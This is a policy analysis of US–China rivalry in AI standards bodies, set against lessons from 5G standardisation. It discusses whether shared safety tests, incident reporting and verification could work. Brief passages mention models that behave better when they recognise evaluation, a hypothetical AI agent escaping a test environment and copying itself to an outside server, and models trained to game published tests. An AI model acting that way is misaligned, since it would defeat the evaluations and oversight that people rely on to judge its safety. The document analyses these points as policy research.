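In a post for the Public Interest Technology Group (PITG), Niels ten Oever of the University of Amsterdam summarises three papers, two of them written with Christoph Becker. The researchers argue that European and North American governments systematically used standardisation to build surveillance capabilities into mobile networks. They add that attackers have reportedly used these same access mechanisms against American networks. By contrast, they found little evidence that China had deliberately put weaknesses into 5G.

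Ten Oever and Becker also make the more serious claim that known weaknesses in mobile standards often remain for years because members block or ignore even simple fixes, and that this may suit Western intelligence agencies. If they are right, open review gives less protection than it seems to, because members may not agree to fix the flaws that reviewers find.

The first claim is largely a matter of public record. As Brown notes, 3GPP writes technical standards for lawful interception, the access that network operators must give to police and security services when the law requires it. Brown defends this work by arguing that 3GPP standardises how the access works and takes no position on whether governments should have it. A common method might also be safer than methods improvised separately in each country. But any built-in access point is a target, and the attacks ten Oever mentions suggest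 that the risk is real.

The second claim is harder to prove because delay has many innocent explanations. A fix can be expensive or stop old phones and foreign networks from connecting, and an operator that pays for it may see little benefit. Ten Oever allows for this by describing the delays as "institutional inertia or purposeful slow-rolling". An agency can benefit from a weakness without having prevented its repair. Stronger evidence would be a record of government delegates, or companies acting for them, opposing a workable fix without a good technical reason.

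5G also provides a counterexample. In earlier generations, phones sometimes sent their permanent subscriber number unencrypted, which let police and criminals track people with fake base stations. The 5G standard lets phones encrypt that number, even though this makes such surveillance harder. Operators don't have to turn the encryption on, however, so the standard solved the problem only on networks that use it.

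## How has US–China rivalry entered AI standards work so far?

The rivalry is much easier to see in the two governments' statements about AI standards than in the standards themselves. In July 2025 each published a plan that treats international rules for AI as a matter of national influence. Chinese experts have taken on more posts and projects in SC 42, the main international committee. The clearest case of a Chinese AI proposal failing after political objections is a draft on face recognition, which the ITU dropped in 2021.

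### Who writes AI standards

SC 42 belongs to JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and IEC, so countries vote in it through their national standards bodies. A new project needs majority support and at least five countries willing to send experts. A finished draft becomes an international standard if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The committee appoints an editor for each project to draft the text and work through the comments. Everyone else has to start from the editor's wording, though the editor cannot adopt anything alone.

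The ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, JTC 1/SC 42, held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. China had shown an early interest in AI standards. New America's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* notes that China's national AI plan uses the Chinese word for "standards" 24 times, almost as often as the word for "policy". By September 2024, SC 42 had more than 800 experts, and about 250 people attended its plenary meetings, according to its *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024).

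In Europe, the committee JTC 21 drafts the standards that support the EU's AI Act. It belongs to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose voting members are the national standards bodies of European countries, so neither the United States nor China has a vote. These standards carry unusual legal weight because a company that follows one accepted by the European Commission is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. SC 42 and JTC 21 can share texts under cooperation agreements, and SC 42 has a group for working with the Europeans. An SC 42 document with a Chinese or American editor could therefore support European law if JTC 21 finds that it fits the Act.

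At the ITU, governments have the final say, but companies submit many of the proposals. IEEE has a separate committee for AI. In some of its projects, the members are organisations rather than individual engineers. One example from IEEE's list of active projects is a guide to sharing machine-learning work between cloud servers and nearby devices.

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance under its own name and coordinates the federal government's standards work. A private body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), represents the country at ISO, not NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new centre tests AI models for security risks, and the department also told it to help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

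China has a national committee that mirrors SC 42 and shares its number. The committee's secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a government institute. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes a three-day meeting of the committee in December 2025 that drew over 400 people from government, industry and universities. Another national committee, TC260, deals with cybersecurity and writes security requirements for generative AI services.

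### Few standards concern the most capable models

Most AI standards deal with vocabulary, data or how an organisation manages its use of AI. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for a management system, including policies, clear responsibilities and regular risk assessment. An auditor can certify that a company has such a system, but this does not prove that any particular model is safe. A developer could assess a model's risks, record why it accepted them and release the model without breaching the standard, even if the model later proved dangerous.

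| Document | Body | Subject | Bearing on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | SC 42 | Concepts and terms | Indirect |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 | Managing AI in an organisation | Indirect |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | SC 42 | Guidance on risk management | Indirect |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | SC 42 | Keeping automated AI systems controllable | Partial |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 (in development) | SC 42 | Risks of generative AI | Partial |
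| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Voluntary risk management | Indirect |
| AI 800-1 (draft, 2025) | NIST | Misuse of powerful general models | Direct |
| GB/T 46347 | China | Assessing how well AI risks are managed | Indirect |
| GB/T 45288 | China | Requirements and tests for large models | Direct, but also covers performance and service |

The NIST draft comes closest to what AI developers usually mean by the safety of advanced models, because it concerns misuse such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. SC 42's 2024 plan lists dozens of topics, from data quality to healthcare and sustainability. The closest to the NIST draft is a possible document on red teaming, in which testers try to make a language model behave badly. JTC 21's standards for the AI Act mainly support the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring. For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a separate code of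 practice.

China leads both SC 42 documents that the table marks as partly relevant. The one on controllability appeared in April 2024 with a Chinese editor, Xiaoqi Cao. It offers a framework for observing an automated system's state and moving the system to another state. It covers automated AI systems in general, so it does not test whether an advanced model would resist human control.

The document on generative AI shows how China's domestic and international work can diverge. According to SESEC, Chinese experts at the December 2025 meeting discussed a national standard on the same subject. Its main drafters came from Alibaba Cloud and were also contributing to the international text. They borrowed that text's framework, but an Alibaba Cloud expert said its technical specifications were unlikely to work in China without substantial changes. Many of those present wanted to publish the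 national standard before the international one was finished.

China's content rules probably explain some of the expected changes. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin point out in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that Chinese AI products must respect "socialist core values", so developers have to filter what their models produce. An international standard is unlikely to include that requirement, although a Chinese one almost has to. If the two texts differ greatly, China will have led work on an international standard that its own companies do not follow at home.

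China's standards for large models are further along. On 29 December 2025, China published three parts of GB/T 45288, which cover general requirements, testing and service quality. They are voluntary but support China's binding rules on generative AI, and CESI describes them as the country's first national framework for evaluating large models. Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two parts, so no American AI developer helped write them.

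Interest in AI safety standards may also be weakening. In slides published by SESEC (2025), CESI describes an international trend away from trustworthiness and towards the quality of products and services. It also notes that the 2025 Paris AI summit's main theme shifted from safety to innovation, and that the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration.

### The face-recognition proposal at the ITU

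In 2019 the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua were proposing ITU standards for face recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) discussed the proposals alongside China's treatment of the Uighurs. China had sent more than a million Uighurs to camps while developing software that identifies people's race from their faces.

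The most disputed draft was two years old by then. Work on it began in November 2017, according to ITU's project record, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). (Teleanu dates China Telecom's proposal to 2019, perhaps because a later draft drew the attention.) The draft set out what a face-recognition system for video surveillance should be able to do for police and businesses. Examples included finding suspects, checking hotel guests and airport passengers, and tracing the movements of people who often appear in the same part of a shopping mall. The system would extract facial features from video, store them in a searchable database, and compare one face with another, one face with a whole library, or two libraries with each other.

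Critics, mostly European, feared discrimination because the systems could detect race, skin colour, age and gender. Teleanu writes that they also complained that the draft did not clearly forbid the sale or disclosure of biometric data. Others thought the subject unsuitable for a technical standard because legislators should first decide when face recognition is lawful. Some accused the sponsors of choosing a study group on multimedia to avoid attention, though people Teleanu interviewed replied that this group had worked on video surveillance for years.

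Opponents first changed the procedure. In March 2020 the group moved the draft from the ITU's faster approval process to the stricter one, which requires a consultation of governments and a final decision that no member state opposes. European governments could now block the draft even if outnumbered. In April 2021, 19 European countries and the EU proposed ending the work in ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), and the study group agreed. The United States did not sponsor that proposal, although it may have supported it in the meeting.

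Other surveillance standards went ahead at the same April meeting. The study group sent forward documents on software-defined cameras, testing video surveillance networks, and edge computing for surveillance, which means processing video close to the camera (ITU, 2021). It also agreed to start new ones, including one, proposed by Dahua, on training the algorithms in surveillance systems (ITU, 2021).

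Teleanu found 33 surveillance projects under Chinese editors on the ITU's agenda for 2017–20. By November 2021 members had approved 15, dropped two and were still studying the other 16. One approved text, ITU's *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), includes a scenario in which an operator uploads a picture of a person and searches huge amounts of video for similar faces, clothes or bodies. Much the same function had alarmed critics of the rejected draft. A related project on recognising vehicles had two of the same editors. It stayed on the faster process, and members carried it over into the study period after 2024, according to ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018).

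Members probably did not reject the face-recognition draft simply because it was Chinese, since the other projects should then have failed too. This draft probably fared differently because it had "face recognition" in its title and had been in the newspapers. Teleanu adds that ISO and IEC had already adopted more than 100 biometric standards, some of which could raise similar problems, with far less public argument. The draft's Chinese origin may therefore have affected how closely people looked at it, even if their objections were to its contents.

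Nobody could use the rejected standard, and there is little evidence about the use of the approved ones. The Financial Times cites experts who say that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. One of them, Richard Wingfield of the human-rights group Global Partners Digital, told the newspaper that African states tend to accept what China and the ITU put forward because they lack the resources to write standards themselves. This is a plausible account of how such standards could spread, but it is general and doesn't show that any particular government has bought cameras built to an ITU specification.

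### Two plans in July 2025

The dispute over surveillance standards reappeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In it, the administration complained that the AI work of international bodies, including the ITU, had too often favoured burdensome regulation or been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for face recognition and surveillance. The complaint has a basis in the 33 projects, but work on the best-known draft had ended four years earlier.

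As a diplomatic remedy, the plan told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in international bodies to advocate approaches to AI that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (quoted in Zhu and colleagues). The first aim puts Washington at odds with European regulators as well as with Beijing. The plan also told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions.

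China responded within days, when Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. The eighth of the plan's 13 points, as summarized in SESEC's *China AI Policies and Standardizations* (2025), is to seek international consensus on standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC. Another is to balance safety and innovation. China also wants national standards bodies to hold more direct talks with one another.

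Zhu and colleagues find the Chinese plan, which offers open-source AI and support for developing countries, more cooperative in tone than the American one. The plan also serves Chinese interests. US export controls and bans have shut many Chinese technology companies out of Western markets, so they need customers elsewhere. Open-source models can also spread Chinese methods without committee approval.

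The two countries' measures differ less than their rhetoric. Zhu and colleagues studied 38 Chinese policy documents on AI standards and found that nearly half support a larger role for companies and the market, with the state guiding and coordinating. Analysts at a Chinese government think tank described the 2023 American standards strategy as a "high-intensity government intervention model", but the money involved was modest. In *The Silent Struggle*, an article for a Washington group that wants the United States to compete harder with China, Agarwal mentions a $15 million NIST award for a centre to support American participation in standards work on AI and other new technologies.

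China also has numerical targets. Guidelines that its industry ministry issued with other agencies in 2024 called for at least 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026, but only for participation in at least 20 international ones. By December 2025, China's AI standards system included 344 finished or planned standards, 64 more than in July.

In 2026 both countries continued to work through the established bodies. In January ISO appointed Laura Lindsay, the American nominee, as chair of JTC 1 for 2027 to 2029 (ISO, *Resolutions adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026*, 2026). In May the Beijing-based World Internet Conference (2026) brought together more than 30 experts from international organisations, standards bodies, research institutes and companies to discuss international standards for responsible AI.

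### Chinese and American shares of SC 42

The United States has the most senior posts in SC 42. In September 2024 an American, Wael William Diab, chaired the committee, ANSI ran its secretariat, and another American led its working group on data. China had one of the 15 officers listed in the committee's plan, who led the working group on computational methods. A month later, the committee reappointed editors to 27 positions (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

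| Country | Officers, September 2024 | Editors reappointed, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 |
| Ireland | 2 | 0 |
| Canada | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 0 | 4 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 |
| India | 0 | 2 |
| Other countries | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 27 |

By these figures, neither rival dominated the drafting. China and the United States each had 7% of the editorships, and one person, Stephen Kwan, held both American ones. Germany, Japan and Britain each had twice as many. The list covers only editors whom the committee reappointed at that meeting, when it had 44 active projects, so the shares for all projects may differ. The figures also group editors by the national body that nominated them, not by employer, and multinational companies can have staff in several delegations.

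China's position has since improved. SESEC reports that by December 2025 Chinese experts led two of the five main working groups, including the one on data that an American had led a year earlier. More than 100 Chinese experts had registered, which would be roughly one in eight if the committee's total was still a little over 800. China had led six published SC 42 standards, all dated 2024 or earlier, or about 19% of the 32 documents SC 42 had published by September 2024. It was leading five more in development. SESEC gives no matching count for the United States.

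Most of the Chinese-led documents are technical groundwork on subjects such as data quality, machine-learning hardware, and ways to measure how well a model classifies things. Leading them gives China some influence over the terms and methods that later standards use, but much less over what a developer must do before releasing a powerful model, because SC 42 has hardly dealt with such requirements.

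China's activity has grown faster in the parent committee, JTC 1. China led 69 JTC 1 standards from 2021 to 2025, up from 32 in the previous five years, and proposed 57 new projects, up from 36, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025). When JTC 1 met in Chengdu in November 2025, China sent 29 experts to a meeting of just over 100 delegates and, SESEC reports, secured a new group on brain-inspired computing with a Chinese head.

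The same trend appears across ISO and IEC as a whole. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, a report from the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney, calls China the most active participant in the two organisations and finds that US engagement has levelled off or declined. According to USSC's *Report calls for reinforcing international standards bodies*, the centre found no evidence yet that anyone had captured or distorted the bodies, though it saw the potential. The centre based its analysis on two decades of annual reports, which record who takes part and who leads but could easily miss pressure behind the scenes.

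### Has an AI standard failed because of who proposed it?

SC 42's resolutions of October 2024 allow a small test, because they name the countries that objected to each decision. The committee considered six requests to hold a ballot on a new standard or specification:

| Proposed subject | Proposed editor from | Countries objecting | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine-learning models | China | UK, US | 7 |
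| Removing personal identities from training data | India | US | 1 |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, UK, US | 3 |
| Data quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US | 4 |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, UK | 2 |
| Framework for human–machine teaming | Japan | None | 1 |

The United States objected to the Chinese project and to all three Indian ones, two of which drew more objections than China's. Rivalry with China cannot explain that pattern. American delegates may have doubted the quality of the proposals or thought SC 42 had taken on too much work, but the resolutions don't include reasons for the objections. The Chinese project drew the most abstentions, from countries as different as Brazil, France and South Korea, so doubts about it were fairly widespread.

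None of these objections stopped a ballot. SESEC listed the Chinese project among the standards in development in December 2025, so it also passed the next stage. Objections are a normal part of the committee's work and often have nothing to do with rivalry. At the same meeting, Britain opposed extra time for a project with a German editor, and Japan opposed a longer timetable for a health report with a Japanese co-editor.

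There is no documented case of SC 42 blocking, weakening or improving an AI standard because of its sponsor's nationality. Zhu and colleagues report that Chinese proposals have met more scepticism in international standards bodies, but the research they cite concerns telecommunications and attributes part of that scepticism to the quality of the proposals. Such a case would also be hard for outsiders to detect in SC 42. ISO does not publish its working drafts or most of the comments on them, so a country could get a requirement softened for political reasons without any public record of it.

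## Which lessons from 5G hold for AI safety standards?

Few of the conditions that limited the role of politics in the 5G dispute exist for AI safety. At 3GPP, companies could measure one another's proposals, did business across borders and needed a single standard so that their products would work together. Some AI standards, such as a common way to report accidents, come close to meeting these conditions, but tests of whether a model is too dangerous to release do not.

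### Can shared tests keep politics out?

According to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA, 2024), technical standardisation used to be about selecting a superior technology, but competition over AI has made it geopolitical. The 5G record only partly fits this, since measurements settled the choice of code for long blocks of data but not for the control channel. The hopeful lesson is that better measurement leaves less to be decided politically. OpenAI relies on much the same idea in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, a September 2026 post that calls for common measurements and incident reporting.

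Error-correcting codes are unusually easy to test. Engineers can describe radio noise with a formula, simulate 10,000 blocks and count the failures. If one block in a hundred fails, they see about 100 failures, enough for a good estimate. An AI safety test often looks for failures that should be far rarer. If a model behaves well in 3,000 trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 similar trials. A model that handles a million such requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. That limit holds only for requests like those in the test, and nobody has a formula for everything users might ask.

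Recent AI models also often recognise when they are being evaluated and may behave better then than in ordinary use, whereas a polar code works the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. A low score on a test for a dangerous ability may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools.

Developers acknowledge some of these limits. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that a certain kind of training run on the company's most advanced models should continue only if there is structured safety documentation. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks. But OpenAI treats that as a long-term goal, because each level of capability brings new complexity that makes it hard to argue as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

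OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of thresholds. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would help show when a model had reached a threshold. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

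Perplexity could work a little like an error rate if developers agreed on the test text and how to divide it into units. But it measures capability, and there is no comparable number for judging whether safeguards are good enough.

A standard that sets a precise number can still be political. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a Chinese security requirement, TC260-003, under which developers sample 4,000 items from each source of training data. They must reject the source if more than 200 of those items (5%) contain "illegal and negative" information, and the Chinese authorities decide what counts as illegal and negative. Wong and Fedasiuk also describe a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank with a category for "sensitive politics", which includes territorial claims and historical issues.

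China and the United States may therefore measure different things when they test for "safety". *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Chinese authorities had started building a benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements by a model). Such a benchmark would reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Agreement looks more realistic on narrower dangers. Wong and Fedasiuk, who are very critical of Chinese AI rules, accept that both countries want to stop terrorists and criminals from using AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

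### Do companies' interests cross borders?

Sheehan and Feldgoise argue that well-run standards bodies resist manipulation because industry leads them and decisions need consensus, so no faction can force its proposal on the others. Each participant's voting power also shrinks as membership grows, and 3GPP has over 850 members. In 2016, European and Taiwanese companies that did business with Huawei or its customers supported polar codes.

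Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Nearly all of them are American or Chinese, and they have few commercial ties with one another. Zhu and colleagues note that Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad limit the use of ChatGPT in China. AI also has no close equivalent of the network operators in 5G, which bought equipment from several countries and had an interest in a workable compromise. Foreign companies that build products on Chinese open models might partly fill this role, since they would lose from rules that shut those models out.

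*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese scientists collaborate with each other more than scientists from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has also been the most common foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. These researchers could help judge competing tests, but they don't decide which models a company releases.

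Business ties across borders also protect against only some kinds of bad decision. According to Rühlig, vendors and other commercial organisations make up 93.6% of participants in global industry consortia for information and communications technology, while consumer groups make up 3.8% and government agencies 0.2%. Such industry-dominated membership works fairly well for mobile networks, because an operator loses customers if calls fail. When someone misuses an AI model, much of the harm may fall on people who neither built nor bought it. American and Chinese developers could therefore easily agree on a standard that suits them both but is too weak for everyone else.

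### Who loses if the standards split?

Rühlig points out that products that ignore a common technical standard work only in isolation, so their makers risk ending up in niche markets. This is one reason 3GPP has survived US–China tensions. *Will there be a 7G?* (2026) predicts that 6G will probably stay within 3GPP, with regional differences mainly in spectrum, deployment and security.

The dispute over WAPI, China's alternative to the security system in Wi-Fi, shows how this pressure works. In 2003 China planned to require WAPI in all wireless devices sold there. According to Zhu and colleagues, the plan almost led to a case at the World Trade Organization, because the United States and others called it a trade barrier. China compromised, and Chinese consumers now use Wi-Fi, as consumers elsewhere do. WAPI remains mandatory in some sensitive places, such as government departments, where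 the state can accept the drawbacks of a separate standard.

Most AI safety standards lack this pressure. A model that passed a Chinese test and one that passed an American test can run on the same computer, and a user may not notice which test each passed. A split still costs developers money. If other countries copied China's rules, Wong and Fedasiuk write, American companies would have to build a separate version for those markets, stay out of them, or comply and accept the damage to their reputation. They compare the first option to the parallel systems that US cloud companies had to build for different jurisdictions. But a developer can skip a small market that isn't worth the expense, while a phone is useless if it can't connect to the network.

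Incident reporting is an exception, because two reporting systems need to work together. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed telling each other when AI incidents threaten national security, according to Curi's *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (2026). Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to keep talking despite their mistrust.

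For such a system to work, both governments need a similar idea of what counts as an incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and copies itself to an outside server, but does no damage. If Washington counts only incidents that cause harm and Beijing counts every escape, each government will misread the other's silence. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition and then specifying which information goes to whom. Both sides also gain from a common format for machine-readable labels on AI-generated images.

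### What replaces patent income?

Agarwal writes that China's influence over the 5G standards allowed Huawei and ZTE to dominate the equipment market, and he concludes that the United States must lead on AI standards so that they reflect American values. But any manufacturer that licenses the patents can build equipment to the 3GPP standard, so influence over the standard cannot by itself explain Huawei's sales.

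The patent incentive is largely missing from safety standards, because a company that gets its test into one usually earns nothing directly. But it can benefit from a rule that it already meets and its competitors don't. Wong and Fedasiuk fear this outcome in countries that adopt Chinese-style rules, because Chinese models would comply from the start. They point to Apple, which has said it delayed several AI features in the European Union because of problems complying with an EU law on digital markets.

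At 3GPP, companies compete to put their technology into the specification because they can earn licence income from their patents. A safety standard offers no such prospect, so a developer may do better by keeping an expensive requirement out. Small developers may not attend at all, since they would have to pay for travel and staff without that income. Governments or foundations would probably have to fund some of the work that patent income pays for in telecommunications.

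Patents also make it safer to share ideas. Huawei could explain its polar code design to Qualcomm's engineers because it could still charge for the patented parts. An AI developer that describes its training methods or the weak points of its safeguards may have no such protection, and the description could help a competitor or an attacker. Companies are therefore often least willing to share the most useful evidence about safety.

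### Does rivalry bring more effort?

Competition between countries can also lead them to put more work into standards. The 2023 US standards strategy was the first of its kind, and Zhu and colleagues see it as a sign that Washington had begun to view standards as a security issue. It led to the $15 million centre that Agarwal mentions. China made 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, many of them related to AI and the internet, according to official figures cited by Wong and Fedasiuk. In her Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) similarly thinks that as the race speeds up, China's AI industry finds it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

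The 5G dispute gives this view some support. Competition from LDPC codes gave Huawei a reason to show a working polar decoder within weeks of AccelerComm's criticism, so RAN1 had better evidence. American and Chinese laboratories could likewise produce better evidence if they competed to publish the more reliable safety test.

More activity does not always mean better standards, as the complaints about subsidised Chinese proposals at the ITU suggest. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which national standards appear to slow innovation, while work on international standards is associated with more research spending and patenting. The second finding is only a correlation, and innovative companies may be more likely to take part, but it suggests that rivalry is more useful when both sides put their effort into a shared body.

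Rivalry may also make developers less willing to follow a strict standard. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind competitors. A race could therefore produce both more proposals for safety standards and more pressure to keep them weak.

### Can each side have part of a safety standard?

3GPP settled the 2016 dispute by choosing LDPC codes for the data channel and polar codes for most of the control channel. Sheehan and Feldgoise explain that standards bodies sometimes satisfy opposing camps in another way, by approving several standards and leaving the choice to the market, as an ISO committee did for shipping containers.

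The 5G division worked because the two channels do different jobs. A limit on dangerous capability is harder to divide this way. Suppose a test measures how often a model helps an untrained person complete a dangerous task. One country wants to forbid release above a success rate of 10%, the other above 50%, and they settle on 30%. If serious danger begins at 20%, the compromise allows the release of models that score between 20% and 30%. It still stops those above 30%, so it may be better than no limit, but the limit depends more on the negotiation than on where serious danger begins.

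Two national limits have a different weakness, because a company in the country with the looser limit could publish its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, and people anywhere could download them. The stricter country's own limit would then give it little protection.

Developers could instead have to pass both sides' tests. 5G phones contain both kinds of decoder, which costs more but loses nothing in performance. Requiring both countries' tests for biological or cyber risks would preserve the stricter protection. This approach would fail if China also insisted on its tests for political content, because American companies would be very unlikely to accept them. The two countries could also divide the work, with one leading on cyber tests and the other on incident reports, as long as both agreed on a minimum standard for each part.

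### When a voluntary standard becomes law

Sheehan and Feldgoise argue that the most important protection against a bad standard is that companies can ignore it. If RAN1 had chosen an unworkable code, manufacturers would have had strong reasons to replace it.

This protection weakens when a government writes the standard into law, as the EU and China sometimes do. Under the EU's AI Act, a weak standard could give a dangerous product legal cover, and companies would find it hard to avoid an unnecessarily expensive one. Zhu and colleagues note that a government can also make a standard matter by requiring it in public purchases.

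The United States may be moving in the same direction. In July 2026 the government was negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies for the release of advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). Two months later OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment and checks that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three policy experts expected that industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. If so, a standard that engineers draft as voluntary advice could become mandatory for companies a few years later.

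In 5G, the freedom to ignore a standard protected companies from bad specifications, and a company that ignored a good one mostly hurt itself. In AI, the developer that most needs a safety standard may be the one that ignores it, and much of the harm would fall on other people. A good safety standard may therefore achieve little unless it is legally binding, although legal force also makes a bad one more harmful.

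### A dangerous-capability test under 3GPP's rules

Suppose a body with 3GPP's procedures set out to write a standard for testing how much an AI model can help a person with basic training make a biological weapon. It would easily find four members to support a study, since the US and Chinese governments both want to prevent AI models from giving such help.

The group would next have to agree on assumptions, as RAN1 did on message lengths and noise. Members could openly discuss the general design, which might compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine, and agree on how long each group gets and what training its members have. The tasks are much harder to discuss. Writing realistic ones requires knowing which steps in making a weapon are difficult, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperation on such evaluations could leak information important to national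 security. If the group published the tasks, as 3GPP publishes its papers, it might help weapon makers, and developers could train their models to do well on the test or to refuse exactly those questions. If the group kept the tasks secret, American participants might lose the exemption from export controls, which applies to standards that will be published.

The project would probably stall here. A trusted laboratory could hold the tasks, but the two governments would have to agree on its location and staff.

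Access to the models would be another obstacle. In 2016 any company could simulate a rival's channel code from its published description. To repeat a test on an unreleased AI model, an outsider needs access that the developer can refuse. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If two American companies found this difficult with public models, American and Chinese competitors are far less likely to exchange unreleased ones.

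A vote would not solve the problem. If a standards body consisted of six American and four Chinese developers with one vote each, a proposal would need eight votes to meet 3GPP's 71% threshold. Any three members could block it, so either country's developers could do so on their own. If the body also admitted hundreds of other companies, as 3GPP does, those companies could outvote the developers, but the developers could still refuse to hand over their models.

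3GPP's methods would help with one later step, revising the standards. It can approve corrections every three months, whereas ISO and IEC usually revise a standard every five years, according to Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. A capability test might be useless after one year, so revisions every five years could come too late.

The group could probably agree on a more modest standard that requires developers to test each model before release, use outside experts, record the tools and time those experts had, and report the results to their own government. National institutes would supply the secret tasks. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols one of the safer areas for cooperation, because the protocols contain what both sides already know. Compliance would show that a test took place, but not that American and Chinese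 scores are comparable.

Each side would also want proof that the other had done the tests. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn general goals into claims that someone can check. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and notes that these methods differ in maturity. Bucknall and colleagues see a risk here too, because inspectors who visit a data centre to check one claim may learn about its hardware and security. A jointly developed method could also contain a hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance, though publishing the design would make such a flaw easier to find.

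### Keep rivals together or start with allies?

Supporters of including China argue that a safety standard is of limited use if it leaves out one of the two countries that build the most capable models. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that American and European standards experts agree that excluding China would probably destroy the international system. In a shared forum, rivals' engineers can examine Chinese proposals and object to them, as they did with polar codes. China can also offer its own rules elsewhere, and Wong and Fedasiuk mention joint AI standards that it has announced with Laos and Cambodia. They urge Washington to compete within multilateral bodies instead of working only with like-minded partners.

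Enemies have also cooperated on safety. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs could be explained without revealing weapon secrets, and both countries were safer if the other's weapons could not go off by accident. Some AI safeguards might meet both conditions.

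The argument for starting with allies is that AI safety lacks the protections that made 3GPP robust. Without reliable tests, a rival can dispute any result. If products work without a common standard, a rival also loses little by blocking agreement. A smaller group could move faster and share more sensitive information. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) describes OpenAI's September proposal as a US-led coalition. Under the proposal, AI safety institutes around the world would work on standards through CAISI, the US centre for AI standards. Agarwal also favours closer coordination with allies, though he wants to offer developing countries an alternative to Chinese standards as well.

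Fort combines the two approaches by giving different standards to different groups. The ratings are Fort's own judgements:

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten US-aligned countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
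| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model reaches its answers, is an odd choice for early standardisation, since Fort also cites a NIST plan that lists it among the topics that need more basic research first. The rest of the division fits the lessons from 5G well. The allies could submit their thresholds to SC 42 later, while both rivals need to be involved in incident plans from the start.

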